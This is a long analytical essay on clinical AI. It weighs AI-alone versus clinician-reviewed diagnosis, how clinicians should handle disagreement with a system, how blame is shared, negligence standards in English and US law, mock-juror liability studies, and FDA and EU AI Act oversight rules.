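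Trust, often listed with answerability, belongs partly under outcomes because a right decision helps only if the patient acts on it. If every patient followed a clinician's advice but one in ten ignored the AI's, AI alone would lead to about 86 patients acting on right decisions, compared with 92 for assisted clinicians. AI alone would lose its advantage if more than about 3% of patients ignored it. Distrust may fade as people get used to the system, so a hospital should measure how many patients follow the advice instead of relying on surveys of attitudes.

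### Whether physicians' autonomy counts

A physician might also object to AI deciding alone because it takes decisions away from her. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), from the University of Tübingen, distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Personal autonomy lets a physician refuse, on grounds of conscience, to take part in a procedure such as abortion, and AI doesn't affect it. Professional autonomy is her freedom to judge what a patient needs and propose it. On this account, she has that freedom only because it helps her serve the patient's health, well-being and wishes, so a hospital may limit it if something else serves them better.

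This seems right. A surgeon who preferred an older operation with more complications could not defend her choice by appealing to her independence. It also follows that a physician has no right to ignore AI support that has proved better for patients, although she may depart from a recommendation when she has reason to think it is wrong for a particular patient.

The Tübingen paper nevertheless concludes that physicians still need professional autonomy, given the present limits of AI. According to the paper, exercising that autonomy requires enough information about the system, the skill to fit its output into a decision, and the freedom to deviate from that output when there is good reason. The conclusion would therefore change for any task in which evidence clearly showed that AI alone served patients better.

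Physicians' independence may also matter to patients other than the one they are treating. Emanuel himself tells Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline. That is a good reason for doctors to keep up their skills, but a weaker reason to let them overrule a more accurate system on real patients, since they could practise on stored cases instead.

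### Is AI held to a double standard?

Critics often ask AI to meet demands that human doctors don't meet, such as explaining its decisions. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of published arguments, includes the reply that doctors often can't give a theory behind their decisions either. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) likewise argue that AI should be compared with how doctors really decide, rules of thumb included, rather than with an ideal diagnostic process.

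*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses the political response that AI making high-stakes decisions must be explainable to be legitimate, whether or not explanations make it more accurate. This view applies better to a public body that allocates a scarce treatment than to a tool that reads scans. People refused a transplant are entitled to an explanation, while most people with a suspected embolism mainly want an accurate diagnosis.

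Hatherley sees another double standard in demands that clinicians warn patients about algorithmic bias but not about their own biases. Opponents reply that algorithmic bias is more dangerous because clinicians can't see how the system works and become complacent, while professional training, lawsuits and teamwork already limit human bias. Hatherley answers that clinicians often distrust algorithms, which makes them less likely to act on a biased output. He also doubts that the limits on human bias work well, and adds that lawsuits and teamwork limit bias in decision support too. His points about distrust and teamwork don't apply when AI is used without a clinician.

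It is justified to test AI systems more thoroughly than individual doctors and to monitor them for longer. A doctor with a blind spot harms her own patients, but a system with the same blind spot can repeat the error in hundreds of hospitals before anyone notices. Once the tests are complete, however, this risk doesn't justify preferring 92 right decisions to 95.

A standard can also be too low. In *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an emergency physician who recently joined an AI company argues that many Americans are choosing between AI and nothing. For them, AI alone could be the best arrangement reasonably available, even if it were less accurate than a doctor. Gupta fears this outcome in India for people who can't afford any other care. In *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare* (2022), Kempt, Freyer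 and Nagel examine the tendency to lower standards in particular settings and defend a relative, local standard that they consider ambitious and practicable.

Both doctors have a point, because what is "reasonably available" depends on the time frame. A patient who has no doctor tonight may be better off with a good AI, but a government can train more doctors over ten years and shouldn't use the shortage as an excuse not to. Where AI alone is more accurate, as in the hypothetical case, poorer patients might instead get the better diagnosis, while richer ones pay for review that makes theirs worse.

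### Choosing a human, and being told about the AI

Patients who are owed the best arrangement may still decline it. They may refuse effective treatment for poor reasons or none, and a patient who prefers the assisted clinician's 92 to the system's 95 gives up less than many patients whose refusals doctors already respect. The argument that patients are owed the best arrangement counts against requiring clinician review for everyone, but a hospital may still offer review to those who ask.

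A patient's right to refuse AI does not by itself include a right to have a clinician replace it. Refusing does not burden anyone else, but a clinician's review takes time that could go to other patients. A hospital could reasonably offer review when it has the staff, tell patients how long they would wait, and give priority to those whose cases review is likely to improve.

Hatherley distinguishes a weak right to refuse diagnosis performed entirely by AI from a strong right to refuse any diagnosis that involves it. In the hypothetical case, the strong right would entitle patients to ask for an unaided clinician, who diagnoses only 85 cases correctly. Ploug and Holm, whom Hatherley discusses, defend the strong right by arguing that people may act on rational concerns about the future, such as the concern that a few companies will come to control AI diagnosis. Hatherley objects that this would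 let patients refuse almost anything about modern healthcare that worries them, such as insurers' influence over treatment. His objection defeats that defence of the strong right, but ordinary consent is enough to justify the weak right, since a patient may decline to let a system decide about her body.

Patients can use either right only if they know about the AI. Hatherley nonetheless denies that clinicians who use AI for decision support have a duty to tell patients. He asks only whether a clinician who doesn't tell them does something wrong, not whether telling them would be ideal. He answers the argument that AI's risks require disclosure by saying that some risks are exaggerated and that hospitals should fix or stop using unsafe systems instead of asking patients to accept them. He also fears that hospitals could use disclosure to avoid blame, by claiming that a patient who knew about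 the AI had accepted its errors.

His reply about unsafe systems leaves out the risks that remain in systems safe enough to use. A surgeon tells patients about the complications of a good operation, and a system that is wrong in 5 of 100 cases carries a risk of a similar kind. The danger of a shield is real, but hospitals can disclose the use of AI without asking patients to give up any claim for harm. (California already requires disclosure when AI is involved, according to the Los Angeles Times.)

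Hatherley's argument covers only decision support, where a clinician still decides. When nobody reviews an AI's decision, most patients will wrongly assume that somebody did, and a hospital that stays silent takes advantage of that mistake. The case for telling patients about the AI is therefore much stronger when it decides alone than when a doctor consults a risk score.

If the information is important because of accuracy, the duty also applies to care without AI. A patient whose unaided clinician is right in 85 cases would probably want to know that the same clinician would be right in 92 with software the hospital already owns.

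## What a clinician should do when the system disagrees

Whichever standard a hospital adopts, a clinician with the final say will sometimes disagree with the system's recommendation. She could follow the system, follow her own judgement, or call in a second physician. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) apply these rules to a hypothetical patient and find fault with all of them.

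### A small clot in a patient who might bleed

A 75-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast pulse. A CT scan shows a small embolism in a minor artery of the lung. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but can cause serious bleeding. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. According to Pozzi and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether clots this small always need treatment, and guidelines allow physicians discretion.

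The hospital has used an imaginary system called PE-TER for more than five years, and its treatment advice is about as good as that of human clinicians. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

### Following the system

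A general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI scan adopts the specialist's reading because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, reason that if a system outperforms the specialist in both respects, physicians should defer to the system. They have future systems in mind, and they allow that other considerations can override this duty, such as practical know-how that nobody can encode in software. They mainly warn that a physician who defers may be unable to explain the advice, so she and the patient can't properly deliberate about it together.

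Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a possible skin cancer with similar confidence. Deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable to them because it has probably learned from several experts' opinions, but they also stress that such algorithms involve trade-offs.

The strength of the argument depends on the gap in accuracy. Suppose a system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a physician in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 260 times, and the system will be right in 180 of those disagreements (69%). If the two are equally accurate, each will be right in half of the disagreements, so knowing their accuracy won't help the physician choose.

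Dr Parker is roughly in that second position. PE-TER is only about as good as a clinician, so the duty that Bjerring and Busch describe doesn't apply, and the case can't refute it. The case is a better test of the argument from expert training, which is weak here because experts disagree about clots this small. A system that learned from their decisions may only have learned which practice is more common.

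Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate AI's accuracy. This objection is weaker now, at least for written cases, because GPT-5 alone clearly outperformed the clinicians it assisted in the kidney trial. Their other objection, which holds up better, is that good average performance doesn't make a system an authority on a patient if it never received the most important details about her, such as how ill she looks or what she says about her last treatment.

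Their description of PE-TER illustrates this, perhaps by accident. They say it compares the patient with others who are stable and "overall healthy", but this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If PE-TER made that comparison, Dr Parker should reject its advice for that reason alone. If it took the bleeding history into account, its advice is harder to dismiss. She should find out which it did before considering whose judgement is generally better.

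### Following her own judgement

Most of the guidelines that Pozzi and colleagues cite in favour of overruling require only that a clinician be able to overrule the system. They don't specify when she should, so a physician could satisfy them while rejecting good advice simply because she dislikes algorithms. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a 2015 roller coaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where staff overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They know of little documented harm of this kind in medicine, although clinicians in simulated cases often reject correct advice.

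A clinician can have evidence that a system is reliable, such as validation on similar patients, without being able to follow its calculations. A recommendation she can't verify can therefore give her good reason to change her mind. This counts against a more definite rule, under which the clinician should prevail whenever she can't verify the output. The rule is appealing because she has to justify the treatment to the patient.

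The rule is more persuasive when Dr Parker can't verify the system's reliability either. If a hospital has never tested the system on elderly patients with kidney disease, it has little basis for asking her to act against her own judgement about such a patient.

Pozzi and colleagues also object that overruling is all or nothing, so Dr Parker couldn't choose a short course of anticoagulants as a compromise. The objection seems unfair, since a clinician who can reject a recommendation can also adopt part of it.

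### Calling a second physician

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis. If the system's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, she must get a second physician's opinion. If the two diagnoses match, she can go ahead.

Kempt and Nagel begin their argument with how doctors handle disagreement among themselves. When a colleague who has seen the same evidence reaches a different diagnosis, a physician has reason to be less confident and shouldn't dismiss that opinion without justification. The two can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to look for more evidence. An AI system can't take part in such an exchange, so the physician can neither rebut its diagnosis nor responsibly adopt it. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis but dies before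 explaining it. They say the physician shouldn't simply adopt his diagnosis, however good his record was, because he can no longer share responsibility for it.

The paper predates ChatGPT. Language models can now give reasons and reply to objections, but this helps only if they accept good arguments and reject bad ones. In the simulated arguments described earlier, GPT-4o conceded too easily and newer reasoning models conceded too rarely. A human colleague may still be more useful to argue with, although nobody has tested colleagues in the same way.

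The rule's effect on accuracy depends on how similar the two physicians' errors are. In this table, the second physician is also right in 80% of the same 1,000 cases, and she decides the 260 disagreements without knowing which answer came from the system:

| Who decides when the physician and the system disagree | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The first physician | 800 |
| The system | 900 |
| A second physician whose errors are unrelated to the first's | 928 |
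| A second physician who also gets half of the first's wrong cases wrong | 880 |

The second physician improves on the system in the third row but does worse than it in the last row, where she often repeats her colleague's mistake. The last row may be more realistic, because in the photograph experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, two people's errors overlapped more than a person's and a neural network's did.

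Pozzi and colleagues object that calling a second physician could dangerously delay treatment. That would be serious for a collapsing patient, but Dr Parker already plans to wait and watch, so a phone call would add little risk. They also worry that the second physician might suggest a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots. That is unlikely here, since they say physicians reserve such drugs for exceptional cases.

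Their best objection is that the rule treats the system's agreement as confirmation, although the physician and the system could both be wrong. This hardly matters in the invented example, where both are wrong in only 20 of the 740 cases in which they agree. It mattered far more in the prostate MRI study, where both were wrong in 27% of the readings in which the radiologist's first diagnosis matched the AI's. Under the rule, a second radiologist would not have been called for any of those readings.

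Kempt and Nagel also acknowledge that a hospital saves less time if a physician must always diagnose first, and that the rule is no use where there are no physicians. They think the need for care in such places outweighs concerns about who is responsible.

### What the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues would have Dr Parker ask where the disagreement comes from instead of choosing one of the three rules. She and PE-TER may be using different evidence. They may have the same evidence but give it different weight, for example by comparing the risks with different baselines. Or the recommendations may reflect different values. Both recommendations in this case are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against another clot and Dr Parker's guards against bleeding.

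Once she knows the source, she can accept or reject the advice, but she can also reconsider her first opinion, collect more evidence, repeat a test, change the dose or refer the patient to a specialist. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that in this case she might settle on a short course of anticoagulants, which carries less risk of bleeding than the full treatment. They don't want a standard protocol, because disagreements arise in too many ways.

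The short course may be a good choice, but not because it lies between the other two. Even a short course risks bleeding without any benefit if the clot is harmless, and it may not be enough if the clot is dangerous. The disagreement gives Dr Parker a reason to consider this option, but she then needs evidence that it suits this patient. Pozzi and colleagues criticise the overruling guidelines for not telling clinicians what to do, yet they refuse to offer a protocol themselves, which is the same weakness. Their classification can still support some fairly definite advice.

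Suppose PE-TER reported a clot on the scan and Dr Parker saw none. They would be disagreeing about a fact, which another radiologist or a further scan could help settle. If the system has proved more accurate than physicians on such scans, deferring to it is a sensible starting point, and it is worth asking another radiologist to read the scan if there is time.

In the actual case, Dr Parker and PE-TER agree that there is a clot but disagree about treatment. Suppose they also agree that treating 100 patients like this one would prevent 3 serious clots and cause 5 serious bleeds (invented figures). Treatment then reduces harm only if a serious clot is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a serious bleed. PE-TER's designers may have assumed that a clot is three times as bad, while a patient who remembers a frightening bleed may consider the two equally bad. As with the two patients with moles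 earlier, more accurate risk estimates wouldn't resolve that difference.

The patient's later health wouldn't show whether treatment was the right choice either. If she took the drug and bled, the decision to treat could still have been right, because some patients bleed even when the expected benefits of treatment outweigh its risks.

| What they disagree about | Example | What the clinician should do |
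|---|---|---|
| A fact about the patient | Whether the scan shows a clot | Start from the answer of whichever is more accurate on such scans, and get a second reading if time allows |
| Missing information | The system never received the bleeding history | Add it and run the system again, or overrule the advice if that isn't possible |
| The size of a risk | A 2% or a 5% chance of serious bleeding | Use the estimate with better validation on similar patients |
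| How much a risk matters | Whether a clot is worse than a bleed | Explain the options and let the patient's priorities guide the choice |

One recommendation can involve several of these disagreements, so a system that shows only "full dose" is harder to use well than one that shows its estimates. With the estimates, Dr Parker could defer to the system on the risks but not on the treatment. This would also ease the conflict that worries Bjerring and Busch, because she and the patient could discuss the risks even if neither knew how the software had calculated them. It wouldn't remove the conflict, since a patient who asked why her risk was 5% might get no answer.

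Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, found that patients may want something different even when nobody disputes the facts. In 2020 and 2021 they interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients about an algorithm that identifies people unlikely to have coronary artery disease. Seven cardiologists and ten patients expected people with symptoms to still want a scan for reassurance. Four cardiologists stressed accommodating patients' needs, even if that meant extra tests. But a wish for a test, like a request for clinician review, carries less weight than a refusal of treatment.

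### Blame for errors nobody at the bedside could foresee

Dr Parker may also wonder who will be blamed if she chooses wrongly. Smith, Birchley and Ives, in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, argue that clinicians are in an unfair position. Developers sell a system by saying it can find things clinicians can't, then expect clinicians to catch its mistakes. If a patient is harmed, people will blame the clinician whether she followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. They call her a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs blame that others partly deserve, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

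Smith and colleagues hold a person responsible for a harmful result only if she acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. Their example is a pneumonia model, never used in a hospital, which learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Those patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them intensively. A physician who sent an asthmatic patient home on the model's advice would deserve some blame, because she should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. She would deserve much less if the error came from an obscure pattern in dozens of blood results.

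The clinician's choice may not be entirely free either. A national body may endorse the system, the hospital may have paid for it, and her insurer and her patient may expect her to use it. One cardiologist in the Dutch interviews thought he would no longer be responsible if strict rules dictated what to do at each score.

Smith and colleagues therefore want developers to share moral responsibility. A developer freely chooses to sell its system and can foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that clinicians will sometimes miss the error. Warning clinicians to check every output doesn't remove the developer's responsibility, because the developer knows that clinicians check imperfectly. Sharing responsibility wouldn't excuse a clinician who followed obviously dangerous advice. All parties would agree on criteria before anyone used the system and apply them to each incident.

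Developers can do more than clinicians about wrong outputs. A developer can test the system on more patients, correct it or withdraw it, while a clinician can only decide case by case, often without knowing which cases are risky. That seems a better reason for developers to accept a share of the blame than foreseeability alone, because a clinician who has read the warning can also foresee that some outputs will be wrong.

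Kempt and Nagel instead hold only physicians responsible. They consider treating AI like a medicine, for which society tolerates some unexplained harm and compensates the victims, but reply that a physician must still make the diagnosis herself, or nobody could be responsible for a mistake. If Smith and colleagues are right, however, the developer could be responsible. The second-opinion rule does have one advantage in fairness, because it requires the second physician to assess a patient, which she can do, rather than find a hidden fault in the software.

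Ten of the 11 cardiologists whom Drogt and colleagues interviewed thought the clinician should remain fully responsible, while four of the 20 patients proposed sharing responsibility with developers. Drogt and colleagues think sharing is worth exploring but object that few of its supporters explain how to divide the responsibility. They add that hospitals, software suppliers and even the people whose data the system uses may also play a part.

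Suppose PE-TER never received the record of the patient's earlier bleeding, Dr Parker follows its advice, and the patient bleeds. The hospital failed to connect its records to the system. The developer let the system recommend a full dose without that information. Dr Parker knew the history and didn't check whether PE-TER had it. One patient in the Dutch interviews suggested that developers should be responsible for the output and cardiologists for its interpretation, but that division leaves out the hospital.

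As the objection shows, blame is hard to divide fairly, but that does not mean Dr Parker should bear all of it. Still, a vague agreement to share responsibility could leave each party blaming the others. Before anyone uses the system, the hospital and the developer should agree on who makes sure it receives the right records, who tests it after an update, and who warns clinicians about the patients for whom it works badly.

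## Negligence law and official oversight requirements

To win a negligence claim, an injured patient generally has to prove that the clinician's care fell below the legal standard and that this caused the injury. The standard is a minimum, and more than one way of treating a patient can meet it.

### How English courts set the standard

English courts rely on the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The patient in that case had received electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and the convulsions injured him severely. He lost because doctors at the time differed about these precautions.

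On its own, that test could let a profession defend an outdated habit just because many doctors share it. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis. The case concerned a child who died after doctors did not put a breathing tube into his airway. The judges thought the argument against using the tube was defensible, so this claim failed too, but courts have since used the Bolitho test against doctors. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a 1999 case in which failing to refer a patient for tests was indefensible because the harm, though unlikely, would have been so serious.

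Judges also look to guidelines, such as those from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service. Following them is strong evidence that a doctor acted reasonably, and a doctor who departs from them should be able to explain why.

Care can meet the legal standard and still fall short of what patients are owed. The unaided clinician in the earlier hypothetical case, who was less accurate than either alternative, could pass the Bolam test as long as responsible doctors still work that way and can defend it. If a hospital owes its patients the best arrangement reasonably available, it would fail them by relying on that clinician working unaided. A patient who received careless treatment but came to no harm also has no claim in negligence.

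### When a better system creates a duty

Berz argues that a doctor is not negligent merely because she declined to use or follow a system that outperforms the average doctor. In Berz's account, a duty to use a system arises only when regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors can find out what it is for, what data it was trained on and where it performs badly. After that, a doctor who doesn't use it has to give a reason. She might say that the system was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or that the patient refused it, but general unease about AI would not be enough.

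A duty to follow a particular recommendation also requires that the system suit the patient and that the doctor be able to understand in clinical terms why it gave that advice. The software could, for example, show which findings mattered most or highlight the part of a scan that influenced the result. Even then, Berz would let doctors depart from the advice if they can justify doing so.

One of Berz's reasons is that an average hides differences between doctors and between patients. A system that outperforms most radiologists may not outperform the one being sued, and it may do worse for a minority that its training data barely covered. If a system is known to be less accurate for a group the patient belongs to, she thinks the doctor may have to tell the patient so.

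Endorsement is a sensible condition because a single doctor can't validate a system. Requiring an explanation for each recommendation is harder to defend. Berz points out that doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing the details of its trials because they know it met clear standards of safety and effectiveness. If AI systems had to meet equally demanding standards, doctors could rely on them for the same reason. Explanations are also an unreliable safeguard, as the conflicting trial results showed, and Berz acknowledges that they can overwhelm doctors. Her article doesn't cover generative AI, so her conditions may need to change for language models, which can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

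Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, expect much stronger legal pressure to use AI. They write mainly about the United States, where many states have stopped treating customary practice as a complete defence. They argue that once a system is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis, courts will treat failure to use it as negligence.

New technologies have become part of the standard of care before. In 1910, a court in Washington State refused to treat the failure to take an X-ray as negligence in itself. By 1928, an Oregon court accepted that such a failure could be evidence of negligence, and by 1961 the need to X-ray injuries was clearly established. Automated defibrillators became standard for first responders about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use. AI could spread faster, since a hospital can send its scans to software running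 elsewhere.

The history of fetal heart monitoring during labour is less encouraging. Early studies suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but juries kept finding against doctors who had not used the monitoring properly. If a court treats a technology as part of the standard of care too early, it can make it legally risky for doctors to stop using that technology.

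Froomkin and colleagues worry most about what happens after superior AI becomes the standard of care. A doctor who overrides it takes "a terrible malpractice risk", so she stops overriding it. Hospitals then have little reason to pay her to review its diagnoses, and fewer doctors learn to diagnose. New medical records increasingly contain the system's own diagnoses, and future systems trained on them may repeat errors that nobody is left to notice.

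They propose defining the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. They also considered protecting doctors who override AI unless the decision was grossly negligent, but feared that this would encourage too many overrides. Under their preferred rule, an override is not automatically negligent, but the doctor has to show that it was reasonable. They leave courts to decide what counts as meaningful review, and they admit that the rule would be expensive and probably temporary.

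The remedy protects future patients but may harm present ones. If review lowers accuracy, as it did in several of the reading studies, the law would require a less accurate process to preserve skills and training data. Review might also produce little data, because, as Froomkin and colleagues note, only correct overrides help to train better systems, and these become rarer as a system improves. Expert audits and practice on stored cases might preserve those skills with less risk to patients. Froomkin and colleagues themselves discuss a smaller corps of radiologists, funded by a tax on AI, who would check its accuracy and create new training data.

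Berz disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues less than it seems. Berz accepts that a system could become part of ordinary competent practice, and a body like NICE would presumably endorse one that clearly outperformed doctors at a reasonable cost. They differ mainly on how soon the duty arises and on what doctors must know about the system first. But fear of lawsuits could change doctors' behaviour before any court rules, particularly if insurers discourage overrides.

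### Four outcomes and who may be liable

Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, describes three routes to compensation. A patient can sue the clinician for negligence, the hospital as the party answerable for its staff, or the manufacturer for defective software. Which of them is realistic depends on whether the advice was right and what the clinician did with it:

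| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician follows it | Usually nobody is liable, even if the patient does badly for other reasons | Possibly the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer |
| The clinician rejects it | Possibly the clinician, and the hospital through her | Usually nobody, if what she does instead is right |

When a clinician follows wrong advice from an AI system, the system's endorsement by a body like NICE gives her a good initial defence. Berz thinks she could lose that defence by using the system on patients it wasn't designed for, or by ignoring test results that contradicted its advice. In a grave case, she might have to investigate further if the system gives no visible reason for its advice. The hospital could be at fault for installing a system without checking it, and the manufacturer for selling a defective one. A wrong answer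 doesn't prove that a system is defective, since even a good one makes mistakes.

If a clinician rejects correct advice from the AI, the manufacturer has little liability and attention shifts to the clinician's reasons. The recorded recommendation also helps the patient prove causation, because it shows what would have happened if the clinician had followed it.

Causation is harder to prove when the clinician never used the system. In the hypothetical case, unaided clinicians make 15 errors in 100 cases and the system makes 5, so the system would have been right in at least 10 of the clinicians' 15 wrong cases. Any of those 15 patients could argue that the system would probably have prevented the error. But Berz notes that English courts are reluctant to decide what happened to one person from figures about a population. Running the patient's old scan through the system could help show whether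 it would have avoided the error, but Froomkin and colleagues point out that this requires the system exactly as it was on the day of the error.

Overriding wrong advice prevents harm, but a patient who was never harmed doesn't sue, so the clinician gets no legal credit for it. Her fear of liability depends only on the two outcomes in which she is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a court finds her liable after she follows wrong advice and the patient is harmed, and *q* the chance after she rejects right advice with the same result. If she thinks the system is wrong with probability *w*, her legal risk is *wp* if she follows it and (1 − *w*)*q* if she overrides it. Overriding is safer for her only when

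*w* > *q*/(*p* + *q*)

If *p* and *q* are equal, the threshold is 50%. For a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding also becomes better for the patient at 50%. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 75% (invented figures), the threshold rises to 60%, so a clinician who is 55% sure that the system is wrong would protect herself by following it.

That incentive might improve accuracy where clinicians reject too much good advice, as in the kidney trial. But it would discourage correct overrides as well as harmful ones, so it could also reduce accuracy where clinicians' overrides are mostly right. A cautious clinician might also order another test or call a colleague, which lowers her legal risk whether or not it helps the patient.

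Aiersilan wants hospitals to adopt protocols that shield clinicians who override flawed recommendations. As worded, the proposal would protect the clinicians who need it least, because a correct override seldom leads to a claim. To change clinicians' incentives, a protocol would have to cover some reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong.

Record-keeping also affects the outcome of a negligence case. Berz describes a case in which an employer had failed to make compulsory noise measurements, which made the court more willing to believe the employee. She expects judges to treat a hospital similarly if it fails to keep AI outputs that it had a duty to keep. Clinicians should therefore record what the system recommended and why they accepted or rejected it, although a written reason isn't evidence that they would have noticed an error.

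### What mock jurors blame

American juries often decide whether a physician was negligent, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Accepting advice to give standard treatment reduced the physician's liability, but rejecting non-standard advice to give standard treatment did not similarly reduce it.

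A later experiment tested how people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that some participants read a version without AI, while others learned whether an AI had detected the abnormality. Some also saw the AI's error rates. According to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells such software, 1,334 adults took part, and 72.9% sided against the radiologist in one comparison where the AI had found what she missed. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants blamed her less when the AI had also missed it.

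If real jurors think the same way, *q* is higher than *p*, and American clinicians have a legal reason to follow advice they believe is probably wrong. Jurors also see only the case that went badly, not the false alarms the radiologist correctly dismissed. If nine in ten of a system's flags are false, dismissing one is usually the right decision. This may explain why, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports, participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew the error rates. A hospital that measures how often its system is wrong would have useful evidence in court.

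The same team then varied how the radiologist worked. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a mock trial with nearly 300 jurors, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made it worse. In one version she read the CT scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other she read it both before and after. Jurors sided with the patient less often when she had read the scan twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

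The earlier studies of who gives an opinion first did not establish that reading twice catches more of an AI's errors, even though it looks more careful. One of the researchers told AJMC (2026) that practices must weigh the extra reading time against the lower liability. They should also find out whether the second reading helps patients.

These experiments are weak evidence about real trials, in which lawyers argue about the system's reliability and experts explain what a competent doctor would have done. The results also may not apply outside the United States. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that court-appointed experts determine liability in some countries. In England, a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury.

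### What official bodies require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision support it does not regulate as a device. Such software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
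3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

For the last criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, which patients their data covered, and where performance is uncertain or poor. The software should also flag missing patient information for the clinician. FDA mentions automation bias and warns against overloading the clinician with detail.

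Software for urgent decisions can't meet the last criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may avoid regulation, while one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is a device. Yoon and colleagues' embolism system uses no images, but doctors would consult it in an emergency, so it would probably count as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", which makes such cases uncertain.

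FDA therefore asks whether the software lets clinicians review its recommendations. It says some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't ask how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. The software is exempt from device regulation partly because clinicians can review its recommendations. If clinicians in practice approve whatever it recommends, patients have neither effective review nor FDA's checks. The guidance isn't binding, but the four criteria come from a statute.

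The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring oversight that works. It classes AI in medical devices as high-risk when an outside body has to assess the device. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

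These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Berz gives August 2026 as the general start date, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

Article 14's word "effectively" is stronger than anything in FDA's four criteria, but the article sets no minimum correction rate and no limit on harmful overrides. A developer could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button and still not know whether clinicians catch the system's errors.

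American professional bodies concentrate on the physician. In its 2024 guidance, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors, holds physicians responsible for how they use AI. Under the guidance, a physician who follows the AI's advice should be ready to explain why, and one who departs from it should document her reasons. Asking for reasons in both cases discourages automatic approval, but a physician can still give a plausible reason for accepting wrong advice, particularly if the system supplied one.

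The American Medical Association wants AI to remain in a supporting role, a position that Emanuel and colleagues dispute. The association's position leaves decisions to physicians but doesn't address how well they should make them, so a physician who approved every AI recommendation would still formally be in charge.

| Body | What it asks for | Legal force | Does it require proof that review catches errors? |
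|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Software whose basis a clinician can review | The criteria are law; the guidance is advice | No |
| European Union, Article 14 | Systems that people can effectively oversee | Binding, from August 2028 for medical devices | Not explicitly |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | A physician who takes responsibility and can give reasons | Advice to state boards | No |
| American Medical Association | AI in a supporting role | A professional body's position | No |

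Regulators could make "effectively" in Article 14 measurable by asking developers to report the correction rate and the harmful override rate of typical users. The results would sometimes show that clinicians make a system's decisions worse. Article 14 would still require that someone can override the system, but a hospital would then have good reason to limit when they do.
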